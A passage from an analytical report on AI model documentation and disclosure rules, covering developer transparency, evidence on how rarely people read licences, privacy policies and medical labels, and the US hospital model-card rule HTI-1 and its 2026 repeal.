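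One possible cause is that some of the original test questions were also in the training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. Developers can measure this overlap, but none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed it. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

A figure can also be correct where the developer measured it and wrong somewhere else. Suppose the drop-out tool finds 82 per cent of the leavers who had been at their school since September, but only 40 per cent of those who joined mid-year. In the developer's test data, 5 per cent of the leavers had joined mid-year, so the tool found 80 per cent of leavers overall, and the developer reports that figure. At the deputy head's school, 40 per cent of the leavers joined mid-year, so the tool finds only 65 per cent. If the document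 had given separate results for mid-year arrivals, she could have worked out the lower figure herself.

Developers often can't tell how their system will perform in a particular school. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a medical system's performance can change with the patients, the equipment and the way staff work, and over time in the same place. Schools differ in similar ways. One school may record a pupil who arrives at ten as late, while another records the same pupil as absent. Software trained on marks from a lenient department can mistakenly flag pupils in a strict one as failing.

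A company could find out how its tool performs in each school only if the schools sent back their results. Even IBM and Writer, which sell to large businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they know little about how intensively their customers use their models, or for what. Results from schools would also be hard to interpret. If the tool flags a pupil as at risk of leaving, a tutor phones, and the pupil stays, the records show a false alarm, even though the tool may have been right and the call may have changed the outcome. The accuracy that a deployer "can expect" under Article 13 is therefore at best an estimate for schools that resemble those in the developer's data.

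### When the document describes the model and not the product

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The company that sells the ranking tool decides which parts of an application the model receives, what instructions it gets and how its answers become a rank. If the company tells the model to reward fluent writing, applicants who recently moved to the country may drop down the list, even when the laboratory has tested the model thoroughly for bias and published every result. The laboratory's model card can't include this fault, because the laboratory had no part in creating it.

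Some developers publish documents about whole systems. OpenAI and Anthropic issue *system cards*, which also cover safety testing and safeguards, and Microsoft publishes notes on its Copilot products. These documents are more useful to a school that uses the same company's chatbot directly, but they do not cover an admissions tool that another company has built on the model. Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish between risks from a model and risks from a particular use of it, and argue that current model cards rarely deal with the second kind.

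The company that builds a school product on someone else's model may not know much about the model either. Chae and colleagues point out that many developers train their models partly on the output of other models and rarely disclose this in a standard way, so a buyer can't tell where a model's behaviour comes from. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, but this duty mostly does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A small education company that builds on an exempt model must still give its schools full instructions for use, but it may have to find the model's limits itself.

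Updates cause a similar problem. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Amazon and Meta, do not disclose how they number and retire model versions. If an education company doesn't notice a material change to a model, it can't warn a Colorado school about it.

### Developers' reasons for saying less

Developers' most familiar reason for leaving information out is to protect trade secrets, and for some information it is a good one. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. But a school looking for faults mainly needs error rates, results by group and known failures. A competitor couldn't copy the drop-out tool just from knowing that it misses 60 per cent of the leavers who joined mid-year.

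The competitor could mention that figure in a sales pitch, though, so an honest company has a reason to keep quiet as long as its rivals do. A rule that binds all of them largely removes the problem. Companies in the same market also disclose very different amounts. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products at between 6 and 61 per cent of the possible points. In the transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's example is not conclusive, because it sells comparatively small models to business customers who want this kind of reassurance, and it may have less to lose from disclosure than the companies with the most advanced models.

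Security is a stronger reason to withhold details about some products than about others. If the instructions for exam-monitoring software revealed that it can't detect a second phone, a leaked copy would help pupils cheat. A pupil gains very little from knowing that the drop-out tool works badly for those who join mid-year. The developer can also send sensitive details only to schools, since neither the EU nor Colorado requires it to publish the document for deployers. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies describe how they protect their models against theft. These include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

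Developers may also fear that admitting a risk in writing will help someone sue them. Wan and colleagues give this as a reason companies publish more about capabilities than about risks. It would also explain why disclaimers are so common. Among the 100 most downloaded models that Liang and colleagues studied, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained one. But this fear is a reason to require specific test results by law, because a voluntary system rewards companies that stay vague or never run the test.

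One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy, and another because it thought this sort of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Writing the document can be quick. For an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. Testing the system on enough different people to produce results worth reporting is more expensive.

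### What to expect under the EU and Colorado rules

The Hugging Face cards were voluntary, and so was most of what the transparency index measured. EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but penalties began only a year later, and Wan and colleagues thought the rules had so far had little effect on the index scores. These audits therefore don't show that compulsory documents will be equally thin. Every company in the index publishes its permitted and prohibited uses, and Wan and colleagues found that disclosure was generally high on basic subjects that the law already covers.

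The FDA summaries suggest that rules requiring a document must also specify precisely what goes in it. Lin and colleagues found that most of the fields they looked for were empty, and note that there is no predefined standard for which effectiveness, safety and risk results companies should report for AI devices. Article 13 names accuracy, so European schools will probably get an accuracy figure much more often than American hospitals get a sensitivity figure. Schools are less certain to get results by group, because developers must provide them only "when appropriate". In Colorado, broad disclaimers may be common unless the attorney general keeps and enforces the stricter wording in his draft rules.

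None of the audits covered education companies, which might do better or worse. Education companies sell to organisations that can ask questions before they sign, and in the index the companies that sell to businesses disclosed the most. But many education companies are much smaller than the big laboratories and have less money for testing.

If developers reported results by group as rarely as the medical companies did, in about 9 per cent of cases, their documents would seldom reveal a weakness that affects only mid-year arrivals. Lowering the chance of disclosure in the earlier calculation from 50 to 9 per cent cuts a single school's chance of catching the weakness from about 2.4 per cent to 0.4. For fifty schools that read independently and share what they find, the chance falls from about 46 per cent to 8.

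## How often people read consumer, privacy and medical disclosures

The earlier calculation also assumed that 30 per cent of deputy heads open the developer's document, and that 40 per cent of those who open it understand it and connect it with their own school. Both numbers were guesses. Researchers have measured much more closely how often people read other documents, such as software licences, privacy policies, medical consent forms and drug labels. Shoppers open almost none of the software licences they are offered, whereas most doctors say they look up drug information every week, and a school official resembles both groups in some ways.

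### Software licences

The most direct evidence comes from web browsing records. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in a working paper of the same title, explain the method using an earlier sample of 66 companies. A panel of US households had let a research firm record every page they visited in January 2007. The researchers kept only companies that posted the licence online without making buyers click "I agree", and they counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least a second as having opened it. Some visitors only wanted a manual or a software patch, so the researchers also looked separately at people who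 had begun to pay. They found 3,534 such cases, and the shopper had opened the licence in six of them (0.17 per cent). Among all shoppers who opened a retailer's licence, the median time on the page was about 30 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

These numbers weaken the argument that a few careful buyers protect everyone else. A seller with harsh terms would have lost at most six of those customers, so better terms would have paid for themselves only if they cost less than 0.17 per cent of the price. Bakos and colleagues estimate that one term buyers care about, a year of maintenance and support, costs around 20 per cent of the price. Shoppers weren't relying on reviewers to read the terms for them either. In 148,552 visits, only three people looked at a page about licences on any of 25 popular review and technology sites. A company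 that sells to a few hundred schools has more reason to worry about careful customers, because losing one large district could noticeably reduce its revenue.

### Privacy policies

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people notice terms that nobody should accept. They invited 543 undergraduates to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Under its terms of service, users would give up their first-born child as payment, and the company could share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Almost three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy with a quick-join button. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although it takes about half an hour to read. The students could not skip the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93 per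 cent agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed the planted clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tends to express concern about online privacy. Seventy-eight per cent skipped the privacy policy, and the median reader spent 24 seconds on it. The terms of service now required users to give up a kidney, and 83 per cent agreed to them.

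The reading times are more reliable than the figures for missed clauses. In the 2022 study, the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns, and only four mentioned the kidney clause. The researchers inferred that the rest had probably not noticed it, but some may have seen it and taken it for a joke, especially as the invitation said they could delete the account afterwards.

The older participants also said that they had spent more than 16 minutes reading the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined. Nobody timed them, but the claim is hard to believe because the same people spent 24 seconds on NameDrop. This is a reason to discount any survey that asks people how much they read. Survey participants in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) were franker, rating how often they accept terms before reading them at 7 on average, on a scale where 10 meant always.

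Reading every privacy policy would be close to impossible. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited. They started with monthly browsing statistics and reduced the yearly totals because people return to many of the same sites.

| | At work | At home |
|---|---|---|
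| Different sites visited in a month | 59 | 112 |
| Multiplied by 12 months | 708 | 1,344 |
| Share left after removing repeat visits | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Different sites visited in a year | 467 | 995 |

McDonald and Cranor estimated that a person visits 1,462 websites a year. The median privacy policy on 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,462 policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own table.) McDonald and Cranor also timed people skimming a policy for one simple fact, and at that speed skimming all the policies would take 154 hours a year.

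The number of sites is the weakest part of this estimate, because the correction for repeat visits comes from comparing weekly with monthly figures and may not hold over a year. Policies have also grown longer. Research cited in *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs* (2024) found an increase of about 25 per cent after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which was meant to make policies easier to use. *Toward the Cure of Privacy Policy Reading Phobia* (2023) cites an average of 4,000 words, or 16 minutes of reading, for 75 leading sites and apps. At that length, reading the same 1,462 policies would take 390 hours.

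*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a school's decision. It involved 293 parents of young children, who were asked whether they would let their child use a learning app. A group of 46 saw the ordinary plain-text policy and had to scroll to the end before they could continue, which the median parent did in 10 seconds. Only 8 of the 46 then passed by answering at least five of six questions correctly, although about 80 per cent said afterwards that they understood the app's privacy terms. The pass rate was 42 per cent with the best of five redesigned versions, compared with 17 per cent with the plain text, but the difference could have been due to chance.

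Understanding the policy made no visible difference to whether parents agreed to it. In the three versions that let everyone consent, 97.3 per cent of parents who failed the quiz agreed, compared with 96.9 per cent of those who passed. Perhaps the policy contained nothing that a well-informed parent would refuse. Even so, a parent's agreement was no evidence that the parent had understood the policy, and a head teacher's signature confirming that the school has read the instructions might likewise be no evidence that the school has understood them.

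### Consent forms

Many patients don't understand medical consent forms, even though they have much more at stake than someone joining a social network and a doctor or researcher can explain the form to them. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a systematic review of studies that tested which parts of a consent patients had understood, describes their understanding as limited.

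People understand some parts of a disclosure better than others. In *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent* (2023), people who received a written form scored 100 out of 100 on the purpose of consent and 92 on their freedom to withdraw, but only 33 on side effects and 25 on whom to contact about them. People who received the information verbally scored 71 on side effects and 63 on whom to contact. The scores suggest a very small sample, so the comparison between speech and writing is only weak evidence. Schools should still worry about similar gaps, because knowing where a drop-out tool fails and whom to call is more useful to a deputy head than knowing what the tool is for.

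Some results are better. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), a Romanian study, participants scored an average of 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard consent scenario. The researchers devised the test themselves and had no established pass mark, so it is hard to tell how good the score is.

### Drug labels and safety warnings

Doctors are a closer comparison for deputy heads than shoppers are, because doctors and deputy heads both act on behalf of other people, use the same products repeatedly and have a professional duty to use them properly. Seidel, Rolander and colleagues (2023), in *Drug information sources in professional work*, surveyed 3,814 Swedish physicians, and 94 per cent said they used the national collection of drug product information at least once a week. In a survey of doctors in Shanghai, *Physicians' Knowledge, Altitudes, and Perceived Barriers of Inappropriate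 Prescribing for Older Patients* (2022), 78 per cent said they always or frequently checked the package insert when they had a question about a drug. In *Physician Awareness and Utilization of Food and Drug Administration (FDA)-Approved Labeling*, which covered a more specialised subject, only 39 per cent of more than 10,000 US physicians said they got information about genetic tests for drug response from the label.

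Doctors may exaggerate as much as NameDrop's users did, and only a third of the Swedish doctors who received the questionnaire answered it. But exaggeration can hardly explain the whole difference between 94 per cent and the 0.2 per cent of shoppers who open a licence. Swedish doctors find the product information inside their patient record software. They usually want one fact, most often about dosing, for a decision they are about to make, and very few people would read a whole label for that.

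Looking up a risk works only for someone who already suspects there is one. *Assessment of Knowledge Regarding Safety Profile, Use, and Boxed Warnings of Fluoroquinolones* (2022) surveyed 573 health professionals in Saudi Arabia about a common group of antibiotics. Only five could identify all eight of the FDA's most serious warnings about the drugs, and 46 per cent knew the most familiar one. A doctor who checks the label before prescribing doesn't need to remember them all. But a deputy head who has never wondered whether the drop-out tool makes mistakes about pupils who arrive mid-year has no reason to look for a passage on it.

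Drug companies and regulators send doctors letters about important dangers, much as Colorado developers will have to notify schools of material updates. Ryan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) surveyed 277 general practitioners (GPs) and 219 pharmacists in Ireland for *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*. Most called these letters their main source of safety news. Yet among those who remembered receiving letters and acting on them, only 17 per cent of GPs and 42 per cent of pharmacists said they had acted on every one. Some letters probably needed no action, because they concerned drugs the doctor never prescribed. In 44 per cent of cases GPs said their practice put copies in people's post trays, while only 9 per cent said it discussed the letters at a meeting. Only about 6 per cent of GPs responded, and they may well be the ones who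 care most about such letters.

Ryan and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 60 European studies, which found that the letters largely achieved 29 per cent of their intended effects, such as less prescribing or better knowledge, and had little or no impact on 23 per cent. An earlier review they cite found that prescribing fell by an average of 78 per cent when a letter announced that a drug was being withdrawn, but by 34 per cent when it recommended restrictions. A school would probably find it easier to follow a notice to stop using a tool than one to use it more carefully for some pupils.

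The timing of a warning seems to matter too. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about possible psychiatric side effects of the asthma drug montelukast. Using US insurance records, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, found that the rate at which patients started the drug fell by nearly 30 per cent, while overall use fell by only about 5 per cent in two years. The Covid pandemic began in the same month, but the use of comparable asthma drugs continued to rise. Patients who had taken montelukast without trouble may have had good reason to stay on it. Still, if schools behave similarly, a warning they receive before buying the drop-out tool will have more effect than one that comes with an update. However, boxed warnings on some other drugs had no measurable effect on prescribing.

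Doctors also seem to use documents more when they are part of a task. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can harm unborn children, so European doctors receive several kinds of safety material about it. In *Latvian Healthcare Professionals' Self-Reported Knowledge, Attitudes, and Behaviors* (2024), the form that doctors discuss and sign with the patient was among the materials prescribers used most. They used the written guide for professionals least, and Article 13 instructions look more like that guide than like the form.

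### Why people do not read, and whether schools have the same reasons

Irish GPs named lack of time more often than any other barrier, and NameDrop's users complained about it too. Time is less of an obstacle for a school. The hypothetical school with 30 software products had 720 pages to read each year. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, that takes 24 hours, about a tenth of McDonald and Cranor's estimate for web users. The document for the applicant-ranking tool would take 24 minutes. A school can find that time if reading the documents is part of somebody's job, but working out what a table of error rates means for its own pupils will take longer.

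People may also expect to gain little from reading disclosures. Most of the events a software licence covers will never happen. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licence when the software was free, perhaps because they suspected a catch. A fault in admissions software could affect every applicant, so a school has more to gain from reading the documentation. But the applicants get most of that benefit, and the official who spends an afternoon reading it may never find out whether it helped anyone.

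Disclosures are at least as hard for schools to understand as for consumers. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites research in which even privacy experts disagreed about what policies meant. Among the parents whom Ma and colleagues tested, only 32 per cent of those with a graduate degree passed the quiz at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent of those whose education ended at high school, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Teachers are good at reading, but understanding AI documentation also requires some statistics, as the drop-out tool's false flags showed.

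Consumers usually can't change a licence they dislike, so they have little reason to study it. A small school may also have to accept the developer's standard contract, but it still has reason to read the instructions, because it can act on a warning without renegotiating anything. For instance, it could tell tutors to ignore the flags for students who arrive mid-year.

People can also get into the habit of skipping disclosures. *Motivating Users to Attend to Privacy* (2024), a review of the problems people have with privacy policies, reports complaints that the policies all look alike and keep changing. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch argue that quick-join buttons train people to treat consent as a nuisance. School staff click these buttons too, at home and at work. They may read their first set of AI instructions out of curiosity, but by the tenth they will probably recognise the disclaimers and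 start skipping them, especially if developers copy warnings from one product to the next.

Finally, people may trust that someone else has checked. The evidence from shoppers is mixed, since they were less likely to open the licences of companies with high revenues but more likely to open those of companies listed on a stock exchange. Schools have better grounds for such trust than shoppers, because a head teacher can reasonably suppose that the school district, the education ministry or a regulator has looked at a product that many schools use. One of them may have, but probably without testing the tool on pupils like those at the school. Of all the reasons, this one probably applies most strongly to a small school.

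### How far the comparison goes

Consumers usually read disclosures alone, once and for their own benefit, whereas a European school must put people in charge of oversight and can give one of them time to read. Neither the 0.2 per cent figure for licences nor NameDrop's reading times are therefore sensible estimates for schools. Doctors are a better comparison, but still too favourable to schools, because doctors have years of training in the subject and look up drugs constantly, while a head teacher seldom chooses admissions software.

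School officials probably also say they read more AI documentation than they do, because they have as much reason as anyone to give the respectable answer. They are also likely to open documents without fully understanding them. Even a document written for professionals may never have been checked for readability. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (2022) reports that EU law sets readability standards for the leaflet patients receive with a medicine but not for the longer summary written for doctors, and that very little is known about how professionals use these summaries. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that deployers can understand, but it doesn't require developers to test the instructions with deployers.

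The result of the earlier calculation depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. With every other step unchanged, a school would catch about one fault in 6,250 if deputy heads opened AI documents as rarely as shoppers open licences, and one in 13 if they opened them as often as Swedish doctors say they consult drug information.

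## The United States hospital rule on AI model cards, 2025 to 2026

American hospitals have come closer than anyone else to testing whether deployers use documentation of this kind. In January 2025 a federal rule, HTI-1, began requiring makers of health record software to describe within the software the AI tools they supplied. Like the EU and Colorado rules, it created a legal duty to inform organisations that use AI in decisions about other people. The US government repealed it in October 2026, effective 28 December, partly on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions.

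### What the rule required

HTI-1 came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

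The rule covered predictive tools. *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes any technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. One example is a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon, which works much like a score for a pupil's risk of dropping out.

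For each tool, the developer had to supply 31 *source attributes*, which together became known as a model card. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| Identity and output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what it produces |
| Purpose | The intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | Uses to avoid, known risks and known limits |
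| Development | How the developer chose the training data, whom the data represent and which personal characteristics the tool uses |
| Fairness | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, and how |
| Performance | Measures of accuracy and fairness, and any studies of the tool's effect on patients |
| Monitoring | How, and how often, someone checks the tool in use, with any results on local data |
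| Updates | When the developer updates the tool and how it corrects faults |

This list was more demanding than Colorado's, which does not include accuracy. A hospital with a complete card could see whether anyone had tested the tool outside the places that supplied its training data. However, the regulation let developers mark some items as unavailable, including external validation and results on local data. A developer could therefore follow the rule and still omit the information a hospital needs to judge whether a tool will work on its own patients.

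The cards had to be in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a guide from a health technology association, explains that users had to be able to reach them directly on the screen, through a further click or on a linked page. The software did not have to show the card whenever an alert appeared, so a busy nurse might never see it. Hospitals also had to be able to record and change the entries, so a hospital that tested a tool on its own patients could add the results.

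Developers of hospital record software had to provide cards only for tools they supplied as part of their own product. They did not have to provide cards for tools that a hospital built itself or bought from another company, even if the results appeared in their software.

HTI-1 also required developers to analyse the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, including errors, unfair results and breaches of privacy, and to take steps to reduce them. Developers also had to have policies on how they acquired and used data, and to publish a summary of what they did. These duties applied to the developer's own work, so they could protect patients even if nobody at the hospital opened a model card.

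HTI-1 placed no duties on hospitals. A separate federal rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. A model card could help with that, but nobody had to read one before using a tool. In this respect HTI-1 was more like Colorado's law than the EU's, which will require schools to follow the developer's instructions.

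### The government's reasons for repeal

ASTP/ONC, as ONC was then called, first made the case for repeal in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule of 29 December 2025. Some of its reasons were political. The office had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, including one on AI safety, when it adopted HTI-1. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under the AI order. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the cards more than six months before the AI order, but said its aims had been similar to the order's.

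Software developers had complained that the requirements were burdensome and slowed innovation. They also thought it unfair that companies outside the certification programme could sell similar AI to hospitals without meeting the same requirements. The office accepted that it had no power to treat all these companies alike. The unfairness is a reasonable objection to the rule's scope, but extending the requirements to the other companies would remove it as well as abolishing them would.

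The office also argued that the cards did not work. The proposal cites one source for the claim that clinicians did not use them, an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make health record software. These companies reported that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with the information while caring for patients. They may well be right, since they hear from the hospitals that use their products. But they also had to write the cards and wanted the requirement removed, and the proposal quotes no usage figures from them.

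ASTP/ONC had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute. It also had no such evidence that the rule had helped patients, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient or untested algorithms or to test an algorithm on local data. It concluded that its original assumption, that hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing and using AI, "was incorrect".

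In 2024 the office estimated that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools, and that for sepsis alone this could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later said it had found no research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI, and that it understood the benefits "are not being realized".

Elsewhere in the same proposal, the office cited usage counts from three large software developers to justify dropping a requirement about combining patients' records from different sources. Test results for 2024 from one of them, Epic, showed that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems. Software that can count those actions could presumably also count how often someone opens a model card.

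ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The office had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still abolished the cards and the risk-management duty. The government expects the rule as a whole, not just the removal of the cards, to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the office had adopted several of its recommendations.

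Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, summarises the reasons given in the final rule. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The essay gives no usage figures to support the first reason. It objects to the third because many decision tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Only the discrimination rule will remain for those tools, and a tool can be equally inaccurate for everyone without discriminating.

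### Critics said the cards had other readers

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the agency was considering the wrong readers, because the cards were for the hospital staff who buy AI tools, approve them and check their safety.

AMIA (2026), an association of more than 6,000 specialists in health data and software, made this argument in detail. It wrote that the information was generally meant for health systems evaluating a tool, not for individual clinicians treating a patient. Health systems ask current and prospective suppliers for model cards when considering an AI product, and what they learn can shape their guidance to staff. A school could divide the work in the same way, with the deputy head evaluating tools and advising the tutors.

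A made-up example shows why it matters who reads a model card. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert goes off 10,000 times in a year, and clinicians open its card on ten of those occasions. That rate, 0.1 per cent, is about half the rate at which shoppers open software licences. Suppose also that a member of the hospital's AI committee read the card before the alert went live and noticed that the developer had tested the alert only on adults. The committee could then have kept it off the children's wards. That one reading would have protected every child there from an alert not tested on children, but it would barely change the usage figures.

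The agency's statement about the lack of evidence does mention administrators, but the only testimony it cited about use concerned clinicians during care. AMIA asked how the agency had searched for evidence and what monitoring it had done. It also pointed out that developers had already paid most of the cost of complying, so repeal would save them only the cost of updating the cards.

Its argument about clinicians was weaker. It said doctors might not always look at the information but would be more likely to distrust a tool whose developer offered none. It also cited an American Medical Association survey in which 78 per cent of physicians said information about how an AI's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72 per cent said the same of performance and validation data. Those answers do not show that physicians would read the information.

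In August 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools that hospitals buy. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased (California Department of Justice, 2026). They generally knew little about how the models worked, and said that suppliers often kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this changed the bias in the results.

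These answers describe buyers who badly need better information. But the inquiry began more than two years before the cards existed, so it is better evidence that the cards were needed than that they worked. Bonta wrote that providers had told his office how important understandable information from suppliers was, but this does not show that they had used the cards. He also argued that the government should improve the cards if hospitals found them hard to use.

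He also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90 per cent of more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025 rated AI transparency as important, though people who join such a coalition are likely to care about transparency already. The coalition introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, which shows that some large organisations want such documents, but those organisations can also afford specialists to read them.

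Neither letter gives the number of purchasing, safety or governance staff who opened the cards that HTI-1 required, or describes a hospital that rejected, restricted or tested a tool because of what a card contained. AMIA accepted that there was "insufficient empirical evidence" to judge how well the requirements worked, and concluded that repeal was premature. The agency's supporters also accepted that the evidence was lacking, but disagreed with its critics about what to do.

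### What the lack of evidence shows

The agency treated a lack of evidence that the cards helped as a sign that they did not. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much evidence would have appeared if the cards had worked. A hospital that decides against a tool has little reason to announce it. Research takes time to publish, and the proposal came out less than a year after the cards did.

Suppose that 100 hospitals restricted a tool in 2025 because of something in its card, and that each had a 1 per cent chance of saying so publicly by the end of the year. The chance that none of them did is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 hospitals, it would be less than 0.01 per cent. On these assumptions, the lack of public reports is strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. By October 2026 the cards had existed for nearly two years, which makes the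 continued lack of reports somewhat stronger evidence.

Even if hospitals had started to choose better tools in 2025, it would have been hard to show that the cards were the reason. Every developer with certified software faced the same deadline and nearly every hospital uses such software, so there was no comparable group of hospitals without cards. AI models were also improving quickly, so hospitals might have bought more accurate sepsis tools that year even without the cards.

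The effect on developers is just as uncertain. If some companies fixed deficient algorithms to avoid reporting embarrassing results, hospitals would have benefited without removing any tools themselves, and counts of how often people opened the cards would have missed that benefit. The risk-management duty could also have led companies to fix their tools. To find out whether the tools improved, researchers would have needed to test the same companies' tools before and after January 2025.

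### What data would have settled the question

The software's logs would have been the easiest place to start. They could have recorded which cards people opened, their jobs, and whether they looked before or after the hospital switched the tool on. But logs would not have covered committees that received the card as an email attachment, so researchers would also have needed the committees' records to see how many tools they had rejected, restricted or tested locally, and what had prompted each decision.

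The government could have created a comparison group by introducing the rule in stages. A random half of the hospitals could have received cards in January 2025 and the other half a year later. Researchers could then have compared how often each half restricted a tool or found a fault in one. Suppose hospitals restrict 10 per cent of their new tools without cards and 15 per cent with them. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study would need nearly 700 tools in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if decisions within the same hospital tend to be alike, but so many hospitals used certified software that such a study was feasible.

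More restrictions would not necessarily mean better care, since an alarming card could also deter a hospital from using a useful tool. The study would have to check whether the restricted tools performed badly on local patients. It should also compare the cards' figures with those local results, because even a committee that reads a card carefully can be misled. Bonta's letter mentions a Texas settlement with a health AI company that was making false claims to providers about its products.

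Without randomisation, researchers could have compared tools that came with the record software, which needed cards, with tools from other companies, which did not. This would have been less reliable, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. The repeal allows a similar comparison between hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and some will presumably do so while others do without the cards. But the hospitals that require the attributes are likely to be the ones that already examine their tools most carefully.

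A large health system can make the model card a condition of a valuable contract, but a small hospital or rural clinic may have to take the standard product. AMIA warned that once certification no longer requires a feature, developers could sell it as an optional extra at a price that smaller or poorer organisations can't afford. The mandate's clearest benefit for small deployers was that it gave them the same information as everyone else, whether or not they could make much use of it.

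The episode is mildly discouraging for schools. Many hospitals have technical staff and legal reasons to examine their AI tools, and the cards were available in software they used every day, yet no documented case emerged of a card helping to catch a fault. But nobody published how many people at hospitals opened the cards, so the episode does not improve estimates of how many deputy heads would open a developer's document.

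EU regulators could collect better evidence by checking the assessments that state schools will have to send them under Article 27 to see whether the schools noticed the limits their developers described. Colorado has no equivalent, so unless someone there starts collecting usage figures, its legislature could have as little evidence in two years as the American health department had.

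## Experiments on whether readers of AI documentation spot problems

The hospital episode did not show whether a model card helps the people who do read it. Researchers can test this by giving a document to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups notice or decide. Their experiments mostly concern one step of the earlier calculation, the 40 per cent chance that a deputy head who has opened the document understands the fault and links it to her own school.

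People with a clear document usually point out more problems than people without one. But only one of the experiments on documentation checked whether readers then corrected an AI's mistakes. In that experiment, the warnings made a clear difference for one of six kinds of mistake.

### A datasheet for a flawed dataset

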